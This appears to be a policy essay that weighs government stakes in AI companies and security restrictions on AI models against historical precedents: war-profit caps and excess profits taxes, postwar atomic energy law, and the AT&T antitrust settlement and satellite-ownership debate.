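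If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would lose most of its reason to favor one over another. Under the Sanders bill, any AI company whose revenue passed $200 million would also have to give the fund half its shares, so the fund would have some reason to welcome a successful startup. A deal with OpenAI alone would have neither safeguard, and any later restriction on Anthropic would look like an attempt to help the government's own investment.

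### Could public votes override a security order?

Public shareholders could not cancel a binding security order by voting. Export controls apply to a company regardless of who owns it, and its directors cannot lawfully vote to ignore them. The Sanders bill does not mention such orders. It protects directors from being sued for promoting the fund's goals, but that protection would not exempt the company from export license requirements.

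Votes would matter more when the government has only made a request. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June without citing a legal duty, and a board with different members could have refused. Public directors could also press a company to challenge an order in court or turn down military contracts.

A 5 percent stake would give the government little of this power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds roughly 26 percent of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and has a special right to appoint the company's directors. The government could also promise not to vote its shares independently. When it took 9.9 percent of Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases, as Iqbal explains.

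Voting shares could instead help the government restrict a model without issuing an order. The Commerce Department needs legal authority to impose an export control, and a customer can challenge the order in court. An administration that controlled enough votes could get the board to hold back the same model as a business decision, which would be much harder for outsiders to challenge. The Sanders bill makes this less likely by giving the votes to commissioners whom the president can't remove over a disagreement.

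Avi-Yonah would give the government this kind of control openly, through a golden share in each leading developer. He thinks control is a better reason than revenue for the government to hold a stake. He suspects control was also the main purpose of the $2 billion in stakes in nine quantum-computing companies that the government announced in May 2026, because quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. If a golden share carried no claim on profits, the government would lose no income from it by blocking a release, but the share would also give the public no income from AI.

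## War production: profit limits and excess profits taxes in the United States, 1934 to 1945

Congress had capped profits on warships and military planes, but in the summer of 1940 some aircraft makers would not take orders under the cap. Congress suspended it to get the planes. By 1942, however, it was taxing excess profits at 90 percent. No government has yet had to weigh a public stake in an AI developer against a security order, but that choice would be comparable to the one Congress made in 1940.

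### Anger over the First World War

Congress had also taxed war profits during World War I. *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, by the Navy procurement lawyers Hensel and McClung, describes a tax for 1918 that took 80 percent of what a company earned above its prewar average. Taxes of this kind raised almost $2 billion a year from 1917 to 1919, more than a quarter of the government's ordinary receipts.

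Many Americans still thought that arms makers had kept too much of their profits. The Treasury estimated that taxes took about 70 percent of the wartime rise in profits, but a Senate committee later calculated 44 percent. Collecting the money was also slow. One of the taxes depended on how much capital a company had invested, and the Newport News shipyard and the government argued about that figure for 14 years. In 1931 the government gave up on the figure and set the shipyard's 1917 tax by comparing the company with similar ones.

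The American Legion, a veterans' organization, lobbied for limits on war profits from 1922 onward. By 1934, reports were widespread that arms makers had unduly influenced the U.S. decision to enter World War I, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*. The Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate, and it held 93 hearings. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center writes that the Nye Committee found ample evidence of large profits but little support for the theory of a conspiracy. The committee also seriously considered nationalizing the munitions industry.

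### A cap on naval profits

The Vinson-Trammell Act became law in March 1934, about two weeks before the Senate authorized Nye's investigation. It let President Roosevelt build the Navy up to treaty limits. Under the text on GovInfo, a shipbuilder or aircraft maker had to pay the Treasury any profit above 10 percent of the contract price. A company that built a ship for $8.5 million and charged $10 million could keep $1 million of its profit and owed the other $500,000, less any income tax on that amount. Contractors also had to open their books to inspectors and hold their subcontractors to the same terms.

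The act required the Navy to build every second ship in its own yards unless the president decided otherwise. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) explains that this kept the yards ready for repair work and let the Navy compare private builders' costs with its own.

Congress changed the cap several times:

| Date | Ships | Aircraft | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | 10% of price | 10% of price | Applied to contracts over $10,000 |
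| June 1936 | 10% | 10% | Companies could offset losses against excess profits |
| April 1939 | 10% | 12% | Added Army aircraft |
| June 1940 | 8% | 8% | Or 8.7% of cost, if lower; contracts over $25,000 |
| October 1940 | Suspended | Suspended | For companies subject to the new excess profits tax |

By August 1942 the Treasury had assessed only about $7.45 million under the cap on profits from Navy ships and planes, according to Hensel and McClung, who call the act a failure. The Nye Committee thought that companies could charge their general overhead to Navy ships, and that nobody could stop them without auditors constantly on the premises. A cap based on price can also reward waste, because a company that passes higher costs on to the Navy may keep a larger profit.

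### Thirty-three planes

In June 1940, while Germany was conquering France, Congress voted about $400 million for Army aircraft, including more than 4,000 planes. At the end of the month it cut the cap on aircraft profits from 12 to 8 percent. On August 9, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a joint hearing that the Army had signed contracts for 33 of the planes.

*Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940), the record of that hearing before the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, describes companies that refused or delayed military work over profit limits or tax deductions. Lewis Compton, the assistant secretary of the Navy, said that six subcontractors had refused to supply parts for $10 million worth of naval guns at an 8 percent profit. An aircraft company had bid when the profit cap was 12 percent, and its subcontractors refused the work when Congress lowered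 the cap. Another manufacturer would not spend $18 million to double its engine output until it knew how quickly it could deduct the cost from its taxable income.

There is less evidence of a general refusal to cooperate. Stimson said he knew of no tendency by industry to hold back, and instead blamed uncertainty about taxes. William Knudsen, a former General Motors president then working on defense production, said the tax question had not delayed an important engine contract with Packard. The Navy had already committed 74 percent of its first round of money. But TIME reported that U.S. Steel, Boeing and other companies were delaying urgently needed plants.

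Stimson thought manufacturers mainly feared being left with useless factories. Suppose a company built a $10 million plant that would last 20 years. Under the normal rules, it would deduct $500,000 a year from its taxable income. If war orders stopped after five years, it would have deducted only $2.5 million and might own an idle plant. Under the proposed five-year write-off, it could deduct $2 million a year, covering the whole cost while its profits were still large. If the plant was still useful after the war, the company would keep it, having already deducted its full cost.

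On July 1, Roosevelt asked for a steep excess profits tax "so that a few do not gain from the sacrifices of the many." The House tax committee put the tax in the same bill as the write-offs and the suspension of the profit cap, so manufacturers could not get the two measures they wanted without the tax. The committee did this despite criticism that it was delaying rearmament. TIME attributed part of the delay to Roosevelt's calculations about what would happen once business had its concessions.

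The bill became law on October 8. The tax took up to 50 percent of a company's profits above a normal level, which could be its average for 1936 to 1939 or a set return on its invested capital. TIME expected aircraft makers to suffer more than older companies, because they had earned little before 1939. The tax also reached the profits of 20 to 30 percent on British orders for American planes, which the cap had never covered.

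The two goals conflicted here, and Congress gave up a limit on private profit to get weapons sooner. But the public lost very little money from the suspension itself. Knudsen said the bookkeeping had been the main burden on subcontractors, because "nobody ever got any money back from them."

The write-offs were a larger concession, since every deduction reduced the new tax, but they still did not attract enough private investment. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), an official history, records that the government eventually paid for most of the expansion. It therefore owned a large part of the new war industry, but it sold many of the plants cheaply afterward. In 1946, U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost the government about $200 million.

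### Renegotiation and the 90 percent tax

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the military ordered huge quantities of weapons that nobody had mass-produced before, so the prices were largely guesses. TIME's *U.S. At War* reported that a House survey early in 1942 found an average profit of 7.99 percent on Navy contracts. The magazine's totals imply that this was a percentage of cost, just below the suspended cap of 8.7 percent. But fewer than half the companies had replied, and Hensel and McClung cite investigations that found very large profits at some of them.

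In March 1942, the House voted for a new flat cap on profits. The War Department objected that a single percentage would slow production, treat some contractors unfairly and be too generous to others. It proposed a different method, called renegotiation, and Congress made this compulsory in April, so the military was partly responsible for the new profit control.

Renegotiation let production start at an estimated price. Once the actual costs were known, officials reviewed the company's profit, considering factors such as its efficiency and the risks it had taken. If they and the company could not agree on a refund, officials could order one. The company got credit for the tax it had already paid on the excess profit.

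The U.S. Supreme Court described one such case when it upheld the law in 1948. Jacob and Jennie Lichter ran a construction business in Cincinnati and had about $710,000 in war subcontracts in 1942. Officials decided that $70,000 of their profit was excessive. After a tax credit of $42,981, the Lichters owed $27,019.

Mark Wilson's *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010) cites an estimate that renegotiation cut the average pre-tax profit margin of the companies it affected from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales. Renegotiation recovered roughly $11 billion, but the Treasury would have collected most of that through taxes anyway. For example, Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, had to refund $3.25 million for 1942, which cost it only about $600,000 after tax.

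Congress raised the top rate of the excess profits tax to 60 percent in 1941, 90 percent in 1942 and 95 percent for 1944. The 1942 law limited a company's total income taxes to 80 percent of its income and promised to return a tenth of the excess profits tax after the war. Under that law, a company that normally earned $1 million and now earned $5 million would owe $3.6 million on the extra $4 million, plus $400,000 of ordinary tax at 40 percent. It would keep $1 million that year and get back $360,000 after the war. Before the war, at the same ordinary rate, it would have kept $600,000.

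United Aircraft shows how heavy the taxes already were in 1941, using figures from TIME:

| | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $126.1 million | $307.2 million |
| Profit before tax | $33.6 million | $78.6 million |
| Taxes | $18.2 million | $61.9 million |
| Profit after tax | $15.4 million | $16.7 million |

Taxes took 97 percent of the increase in United's reported profit, or 87 percent if the $5 million it set aside for the end of war production counts as profit. Other plane builders had a similar experience. TIME found that the profits of five leading companies rose 21 percent in the first half of 1941, compared with 30 percent for a broad group of industrial companies. The aircraft industry's trade group, now the Aerospace Industries Association, complained that taxes and renegotiation left its members with thinner margins than General Motors.

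The excess profits tax raised about $40 billion during the war. The government spent this money on weapons, so citizens received no dividend. They benefited because the government could borrow less or tax them less than it otherwise would have. Ordinary workers still paid much more tax than before the war, as the number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945.

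### Did production win?

On one reading, the government put production ahead of distribution. Congress dropped the profit cap as soon as it seemed to delay aircraft production, and didn't set the 90 percent excess profits tax rate until two years later. Hensel and McClung quote the under secretary of war saying that the armed forces "are more interested in getting the goods than anything else." The excess profits tax also ended soon after the fighting, at the close of 1945.

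Other historians stress how much of corporate profits the government could take because of the war. American factories doubled their output of military aircraft from nearly 48,000 in 1942 to about 96,000 in 1944, while the excess profits tax was at its highest. The tax also covered all kinds of corporations, while the profit cap had applied to only a few industries.

Both readings are right about part of the period, but neither explains why an 8 percent cap drove suppliers away in 1940 when a 90 percent tax did not in 1943. In 1940 a parts maker could refuse a Navy order and earn more from civilian customers or the British. The later tax applied to profits from any customer, so there was much less to gain by refusing. By 1943 the government had also banned much civilian production and was paying for many of the factories, which removed the risk that Stimson had described. Manufacturers also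 had strong patriotic reasons to cooperate after Pearl Harbor.

Many business leaders fought the controls. UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* describes Wilson's evidence that they cooperated with the government but also resented what they saw as overreach. Northern Pump, a Navy contractor, published a pamphlet in 1942 that called renegotiation a step "towards losing the war." Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson disagreed. He argued that limiting excessive profits helped the war effort because such profits would damage the morale of soldiers and civilians.

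Business won some of these fights. In February 1944, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto of a tax bill that raised far less than he had requested. He called the bill relief "not for the needy but for the greedy." National security did not require this defeat for those who wanted wartime gains shared more widely, since the president running the war had asked for higher taxes.

### Conscription and the demand to tax wealth

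The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that war made such taxes possible because people support heavy taxes on the rich when they believe the state has given the rich an unfair advantage. In their account, mass conscription creates that belief, because the state takes young men's labor, and sometimes their lives, while owners of capital profit from war orders. People then see a steep tax as compensation. Campaigners in the First World War called it the "conscription of wealth."

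Scheve and Stasavage collected top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They counted a country as mobilized if it was at war and at least 2 percent of its people were in the military. Countries that mobilized for the First World War raised their top rates much more than countries that stayed out. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Giving more people the vote had much less effect on top rates.

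American politics in the 1940s fits the theory well. Roosevelt signed the draft law on September 16, 1940, three weeks before he signed the excess profits tax. When the Supreme Court upheld renegotiation, it compared a contractor's lost profits with a drafted soldier's sacrifice of "comfort, security, and life itself." Wilson quotes a New York lawyer who told Patterson that nobody should make excessive profits "while the cream of our youth are suffering and dying."

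Critics point out that mass wars are also very expensive, so governments may have taxed the rich simply because they had the money. Scheve and Stasavage can answer that Britain's long wars against Napoleon were expensive too, yet its income tax never rose above 10 percent. Lukas Haffert, a political scientist, argues that wartime destruction has to be considered alongside mobilization. The theory also doesn't easily explain the 1930s, when the top American income tax rate rose from 25 to 79 percent in peacetime. Top rates can also be misleading, because very few people may earn enough to pay them.

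Later American wars offer a rough test of how much the number of soldiers matters:

| War and year | Share of Americans on active duty | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1918 | 2.8% | Up to 80% on excess profits |
| Second World War, 1945 | 8.6% | 95% on excess profits |
| Korea, 1952 | 2.3% | 30% on excess profits |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 1.8% | 10% surcharge on income taxes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 0.5% | Cuts, including on dividends |

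Congress taxed excess profits in all three wars that passed the 2 percent mark and in neither of the other two. But the wars with more soldiers also tended to cost more relative to the economy, so the table can't show whether Congress imposed the tax because of wartime sacrifice or because the government needed money.

If Scheve and Stasavage are right, a military contest that needs a few thousand engineers instead of millions of soldiers gives the public a weaker claim to a share of AI profits. Supporters of taxing or sharing those profits would have to point to another sacrifice, such as lost jobs. Such an argument can succeed without mass mobilization. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the European Union agreed that its members should take at least 33 percent of fossil fuel companies' profits above a level based on their recent average. No member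 country was at war, but citizens were paying much higher energy bills while the companies prospered.

The public also had leverage in 1940, apart from conscription, because manufacturers wanted write-offs and relief from the profit cap, which only Congress could grant. Congress kept both in the same bill as the excess profits tax, so manufacturers had to accept the tax to get them. A legislature can make this kind of bargain even when a contest needs few soldiers.

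## Atomic energy: security control and the promise of public benefit, 1945 to 1954

In 1940, Congress had to bargain with manufacturers over profits because the government needed them to build its planes. It had much less need to bargain over atomic energy in 1945, because the government had spent about $2 billion on the wartime Manhattan Project and owned the factories, the plutonium and most of the knowledge. Congress could therefore decide how much of the technology to reserve for the military and how much to use for the public.

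Many people expected atomic energy to benefit the public enormously. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes predictions of atomic power plants in individual homes and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people cool in summer. A senator from Wyoming hoped for greater freedom "from toil, from hunger, and from disease."

### Military or civilian control

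The War Department began planning the peacetime management of atomic energy in 1944. Its proposal reached Congress in October 1945 as the May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill would have created a powerful part-time commission on which military officers could serve. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

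Many of the project's scientists objected because they opposed military control of research and wanted to exchange scientific information freely now that the war was over, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. The opponents became political activists, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and President Truman withdrew his support for the bill. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge.

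According to Atomic Archive, Groves thought McMahon's bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. His side gained support in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. The act Truman signed on August 1 was a compromise. Five civilians would run a new Atomic Energy Commission, but a military officer would head its weapons division. A committee of officers could also object to the commission's decisions, and the secretary of war or the Navy could take the objection to the president.

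The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy but had done much less to open it up. Mazuzan and Walker point out that civilian control did not mean looser control. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government throughout their careers, championed a complete government monopoly.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* begins by declaring that atomic energy should be used to improve the public welfare, raise the standard of living, strengthen free competition, and promote world peace. The commission had to pursue these goals only "so far as practicable," and always subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security." Congress had thus already decided for the commissioners that defense came first if it conflicted with public welfare.

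The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell it. Universities and hospitals could borrow small amounts of fissionable material for research and treatment.

No company or city could own a power reactor, because reactors that run on uranium normally make some plutonium, and Congress reserved plutonium production almost entirely for the commission. Before licensing any other commercial use, the commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict any license that might foster a monopoly.

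The limits on patents served both defense and the public. A patent gives an inventor temporary exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and compensated the owners. For important civilian inventions, the commission could let licensed companies use a patent without its owner's consent if they paid a reasonable royalty. Byron Miller, who helped write the law, described these rules in 1948 as a way to protect secrets and also serve the public interest in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense" (quoted in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*).

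Secrecy did more to limit the public benefit. Congress created a category called "restricted data" for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Restricted data was secret as soon as somebody wrote it down or thought of it, whereas other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. It stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would be safe. Because the category included power as well as bombs, an engineer who wanted to design an atomic power plant first needed an FBI background check. Anyone who passed restricted data to a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years, or face life imprisonment or death if they had meant to harm the United States and the jury recommended it.

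Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

### Weapons before electricity

The United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and about 1,700 in 1954, according to a later government count. The civilian program's best-known success in generating electricity in that period came in December 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs.

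The commission spent about $1.9 billion in fiscal 1954, mostly on weapons and the plants that made material for them. Its plan that year for five experimental power reactors would have cost about $200 million over five years. That averages $40 million a year, or roughly 2 percent of its fiscal 1954 spending.

Mazuzan and Walker write that the commission postponed major civilian projects until the weapons program was on a sound footing. Weapons and civilian power competed for scarce uranium. Civilian reactors became an even lower priority after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

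Defense explains only part of the delay. Nobody yet knew how to build a reactor that could compete with coal. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, told a business audience in Detroit in 1947 that atomic power was still far off. Military work also helped the civilian program. The first large American atomic power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a type of reactor that the Navy had developed for submarines. Without the Navy, a civilian program might have had more uranium and engineers, but it would have had to pay for that research itself.

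Medicine benefited much sooner. Reactors can make radioactive isotopes that doctors use for diagnosis and treatment, and Congress told the commission to give preference to medical and research users in distributing them. In 1948 the commission began supplying some isotopes free for cancer research. Producing isotopes used little uranium and sharing them revealed little about bombs, so the program barely conflicted with military needs.

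Some scientists still found the commission too timid. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan), the second volume of the commission's official history, gives the example of Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for McMahon's bill. In 1947 he pressed the commission to send isotopes abroad, and a year later he accused its leaders of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces."

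### Companies get access first

Secrecy also gave some companies a head start. The commission hired contractors such as General Electric and Union Carbide to run its plants, so their engineers learned the technology at public expense. In 1950 the chemical company Monsanto offered to build reactors with its own money and sell plutonium to the government and electricity to the public. The commission responded in 1951 with a program that gave security clearances to engineers from interested companies and let them study its reactor designs. Detroit Edison, Dow Chemical and several other large companies took part.

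Marks, a former general counsel of the commission, wrote in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that publicly owned electricity suppliers did not join these studies until late 1953. Marks was not sure whether they had lacked initiative or money, or whether the commission had not welcomed them. By then the private companies knew enough to tell Congress in detail what law they wanted, while the public suppliers mostly asked Congress to wait.

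Lilienthal also wanted to end the government's monopoly. Soon after leaving the commission in 1950, he wrote that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than atomic energy in America. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, also favored private development. But companies did not want to pay the full cost, and told Congress that year that they would need government help. At Shippingport, the commission owned the reactor, while Duquesne Light, a private utility, owned the turbines, bought the steam and sold the electricity.

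### The 1954 act and the fight over public power

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* again promised that atomic energy would contribute to the general welfare and again made defense the "paramount objective." But companies licensed by the commission could now own reactors and run them on government-owned fuel.

The bills, hearings and debates behind this act fill three enormous volumes, according to the Justice Department (1957). Much of the argument continued an older dispute over who should supply electricity. Private utilities had about 65 percent of the country's generating capacity in 1954, while public systems and customer-owned cooperatives had almost 20 percent. The public share had been 4 or 5 percent in 1932. Marks attributes most of the growth to federal dams, because Congress usually gave public systems and cooperatives first claim on their cheap power.

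Supporters of public power argued that atomic energy, developed with about $12 billion of taxpayers' money, should belong to everyone, just as a river does. According to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*, many Democrats thought that only the government should run atomic power plants.

Democratic senators held up the bill for almost two weeks in July 1954. They won a vote on an amendment by Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945. The amendment would have let federal agencies build commercial atomic plants and sell the power to public systems first. House and Senate negotiators then removed it from the final bill.

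Patents caused another fight. Critics feared that the few companies with access to secret information would patent the basic technology before anyone else could compete. The Senate rejected the negotiators' first version of the bill largely because it did too little to prevent this. The final act let the commission require the owners of important patents to license them to competitors, but only if the owners had applied for the patents before September 1959.

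| What supporters of public power wanted | What Congress decided | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Continued government monopoly | Companies may own reactors | A mostly public industry became unlikely |
| Federal commercial plants | The commission may not build them | A later Congress could still change this |
| First claim on commercial licenses | Granted | Little if fuel was plentiful |
| First claim on power from the commission's own reactors | Granted | Little, since they produced almost none for sale |
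| Compulsory patent licensing | Granted for five years | Competitors could enter, but had to pay royalties |

Marks thought these terms would help public suppliers keep their share of the market but not expand it. He explained that being first in line for a license was worth less for atomic plants than it had been for dams. A river has only a few good dam sites, so a site licensed to a city is lost to private companies, whereas atomic plants need only customers and fuel, so both applicants can usually build. Marks also played down the loss of Johnson's amendment, because Congress would still have had to vote money for any federal plant.

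A city and a private utility would both have needed a license and followed the same secrecy rules, so national security did not decide this dispute. But security had been the main reason for the government's monopoly in 1946. As Marks points out, Congress had adopted the monopoly reluctantly, and most of its reasons for doing so had changed by 1954. Public ownership of reactors had been largely a by-product of security policy, and it lost much of its political support once Congress thought private companies could operate reactors safely under license.

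### What the public got for its money

The public did get electricity, but slowly. Until Shippingport opened in December 1957, the commission had very little electricity to sell. A reactor in West Milton, New York, produced a small, unreliable supply, which the commission priced at 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, far below what it cost to make. Public and private utilities fought over it anyway. Marks thought they mainly wanted the prestige, although the public utilities also hoped to set a precedent for their right to buy first.

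Marks cited a forecast that the United States would have between 1 million and 13 million kilowatts of atomic capacity by 1965. It had slightly less than 1 million. Atomic plants eventually supplied almost a fifth of American electricity, but customers paid for it in their ordinary bills and got no discount for having funded the research.

The patents mostly helped companies, and citizens received no dividend. The commission let American companies use its patents without paying royalties, which was a fair way to spread the technology among competitors but brought the Treasury no income. It charged for fuel in commercial reactors but could lend materials to experimental ones free of charge.

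The public also took on new risks. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million to compensate victims of a reactor accident if private insurance ran out, because companies would not build large plants without that protection.

Public ownership might not have produced a better return, since the early reactors lost money. A public utility in Nebraska persuaded the commission to pay for a reactor at Hallam, which opened in the early 1960s and closed in 1964 after technical problems. If the government had owned the whole industry, taxpayers would have borne many more such losses. In any case, most of the public's $12 billion had bought weapons, and the fairest test of that spending is whether the weapons made the country safer.

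### How closely AI resembles atomic energy

The largest difference between atomic energy and AI is ownership. The government paid for atomic energy from the start, so it could keep the technology in 1946 without buying out an industry. Private investors have paid for most of the leading AI models. Public money supported some of the earlier research behind them, but a claim that taxpayers already own the technology would be much weaker for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1954. That is one reason supporters of a public share in AI rely on the argument that models learned from everyone's work. Proposed government AI projects would be closer to the atomic program, because the state would help pay for them.

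Consumers did not yet use atomic power in 1946, so secrecy withheld a benefit they only hoped to have. More than a billion people already use AI, and the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off paying customers overnight. Voters are more likely to notice and resist losing something they already use, which should make strict secrecy harder to maintain for AI than it was for atomic energy.

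Fissionable material was also easier to control than AI models are. It was scarce, and making it took enormous factories, so the commission could supply it in amounts too small for a bomb. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely. Advanced chips are more like fissionable material, because they too are physical goods that only a few factories can make.

Like today's AI industry, the atomic program depended on private companies for skilled staff. The commission kept the Manhattan Project's contractors because it saw no practical way to hire all their scientists and engineers itself. Those contractors, and the utilities that got clearances in 1951, learned the technology before their competitors and helped shape the law. Trusted partners with early access to AI models could gain a similar advantage, even if officials choose them purely for security reasons.

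However, Congress was much more involved in 1946. It wrote the atomic controls into a public law, set up an 18-member joint committee to supervise the commission, and required a report on the effects of each new commercial use. In 2026, the Trump administration controlled the release of AI models under a framework it had not published. The atomic commission kept far more secrets, but the law authorizing that secrecy was public.

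## Telephones and satellites: military interests against antitrust and public ownership

The government owned atomic energy from the start, but it depended on a private monopoly for telephones. AT&T and its companies, known together as the Bell System, provided most local and nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. The Justice Department sued to break up the company in 1949 and 1974, and the Defense Department objected both times. Between the two suits, Congress had to decide who would own communications satellites.

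A successful antitrust suit can let other companies into a market and lower the prices customers pay, but it does not pay the public a dividend. It therefore serves the distributive goal mainly by widening access.

### The 1949 suit and the Pentagon's letter

In January 1949, the Justice Department accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolizing telephone equipment. The Bell telephone companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. Regulators let telephone companies charge enough to cover their costs, so an overpriced switchboard could raise customers' bills. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and license its patents to everyone on equal terms.

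The military relied on the same companies. Western Electric and Bell Laboratories were developing the Nike antiaircraft missile system. Four months after the suit began, President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Air Force later agreed to pay AT&T and Western Electric $240 million a year for the telephone circuits of a national air defense system, TIME reported.

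In 1952, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended. AT&T said that preparing for trial would take important people away from defense projects. Lovett forwarded the request to the attorney general, although nobody in his department had checked AT&T's claim. The attorney general refused. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1982), Judge Harold Greene's opinion in the second suit, summarizes the House investigation that reported these details.

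AT&T had more success after President Eisenhower took office in 1953. That July, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that losing Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" behind critical defense projects. Wilson's department had asked AT&T to explain why the military should want the case to end, and the letter he signed was almost identical to the company's draft.

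Brownell may not have needed persuading. About two weeks earlier, he had met AT&T's general counsel at a conference in West Virginia and, according to the lawyer's notes, said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." History of Computer Communications reports that his antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as possible quickly. The military's objection gave both officials a respectable reason to end the case, which they already seemed inclined to do.

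The Justice Department and AT&T reached a settlement in December 1955, and a judge approved it the next month after a hearing with a six-page transcript. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to limit itself to regulated communications and government work, and license its existing patents free of charge and its later ones for a reasonable royalty. In 1954, Congress had also required the owners of some atomic patents to license them, but had let them collect royalties.

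The settlement partly achieved the strategic goal. The military kept its contractor whole, while rival manufacturers and telephone customers lost the competition that a breakup might have brought. In a 1981 ruling, also called *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.*, Greene wrote that the settlement rested at least partly on defense considerations. But opening the patents did the military very little harm, because AT&T could share its inventions without splitting up its engineering teams.

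### What other companies did with Bell's patents

The settlement opened 7,820 Bell patents. To find out whether this helped other inventors, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues counted how often later patents cited the Bell patents (*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on innovation. Because citations can also rise when a whole field is growing, the economists matched each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same technical field and year, with the same number of earlier citations.

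They found that free licensing increased follow-on innovation, measured by other companies' citations of Bell's patents, by 17 percent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

Watzinger and colleagues found in the 2020 version of the study that the gain lasted only outside telecommunications. A company that made computers or measuring instruments could use a Bell invention and sell the result to anyone, but one that built a better telephone switch faced the problem that the Bell System bought its switches from Western Electric. Free patents did little for competitors who had nobody to sell to. The demand that the Justice Department dropped in 1956 might have changed this.

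Defense work probably made the patents more useful to outsiders. Bell Laboratories had done a great deal of military research during the Second World War, which took it into fields far from telephone service, such as radar. The settlement let civilian companies build on some of that work without paying for it.

Citations do not show how much the public gained, because they count new patents rather than lower prices or better products, and many patents are worth little. A free patent is also worth less to a company that lacks the practical knowledge to use it. The judge who approved the settlement thought that licensees would get a general explanation of AT&T's know-how along with drawings and specifications, but Greene noted that AT&T read its duty more narrowly and did not correct the judge.

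### Who should own communications satellites?

In July 1962, AT&T's Telstar satellite carried live television across the Atlantic. AT&T had paid for the satellite and reimbursed NASA for the launch. But the government had spent billions of dollars developing rockets, and no company could reach orbit without them.

The Kennedy administration wanted a private corporation, regulated by the government and later named Comsat, to own the American part of a global satellite system. Comsat could negotiate with foreign countries itself, with the State Department advising on foreign policy, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Move On Satellite* (1962).

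A small group of Democratic senators, including Estes Kefauver and Albert Gore of Tennessee and Wayne Morse of Oregon, argued that the public should own the satellite system and receive its profits because taxpayers had borne the cost and risk of developing space technology. TIME's *The Congress* reported that they called the bill a "giveaway," mainly to AT&T. They were also concerned about competition. In Seavey's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985), Fensterwald, who was staff director of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee during the debate, recalled antitrust as the major issue. AT&T owned undersea telephone cables and might not hurry to replace them with satellites.

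The administration wanted a working system before the Soviet Union had one, and it thought that experienced companies would build one sooner than a new government agency would. Its opponents could reply that an agency would hire the same companies. Comsat relied on publicly funded research. Its first satellite, Early Bird, which reached orbit in April 1965, had a design that Hughes Aircraft based on satellites it had built for NASA.

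### The filibuster and the division of shares

The Senate normally lets members speak for as long as they like, so a few senators can prevent a vote by continuing to talk, a tactic called a filibuster. Morse and his allies filibustered for seven days in August 1962. To stop them, the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, proposed cloture, a limit on debate that then needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

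Mansfield made his final appeal while two Soviet cosmonauts were in orbit, and asked, "Will the Senate continue to dawdle?" The motion for cloture, which cuts off debate, passed by 63 votes to 27, only three more than it needed. The Senate had last approved one in 1927.

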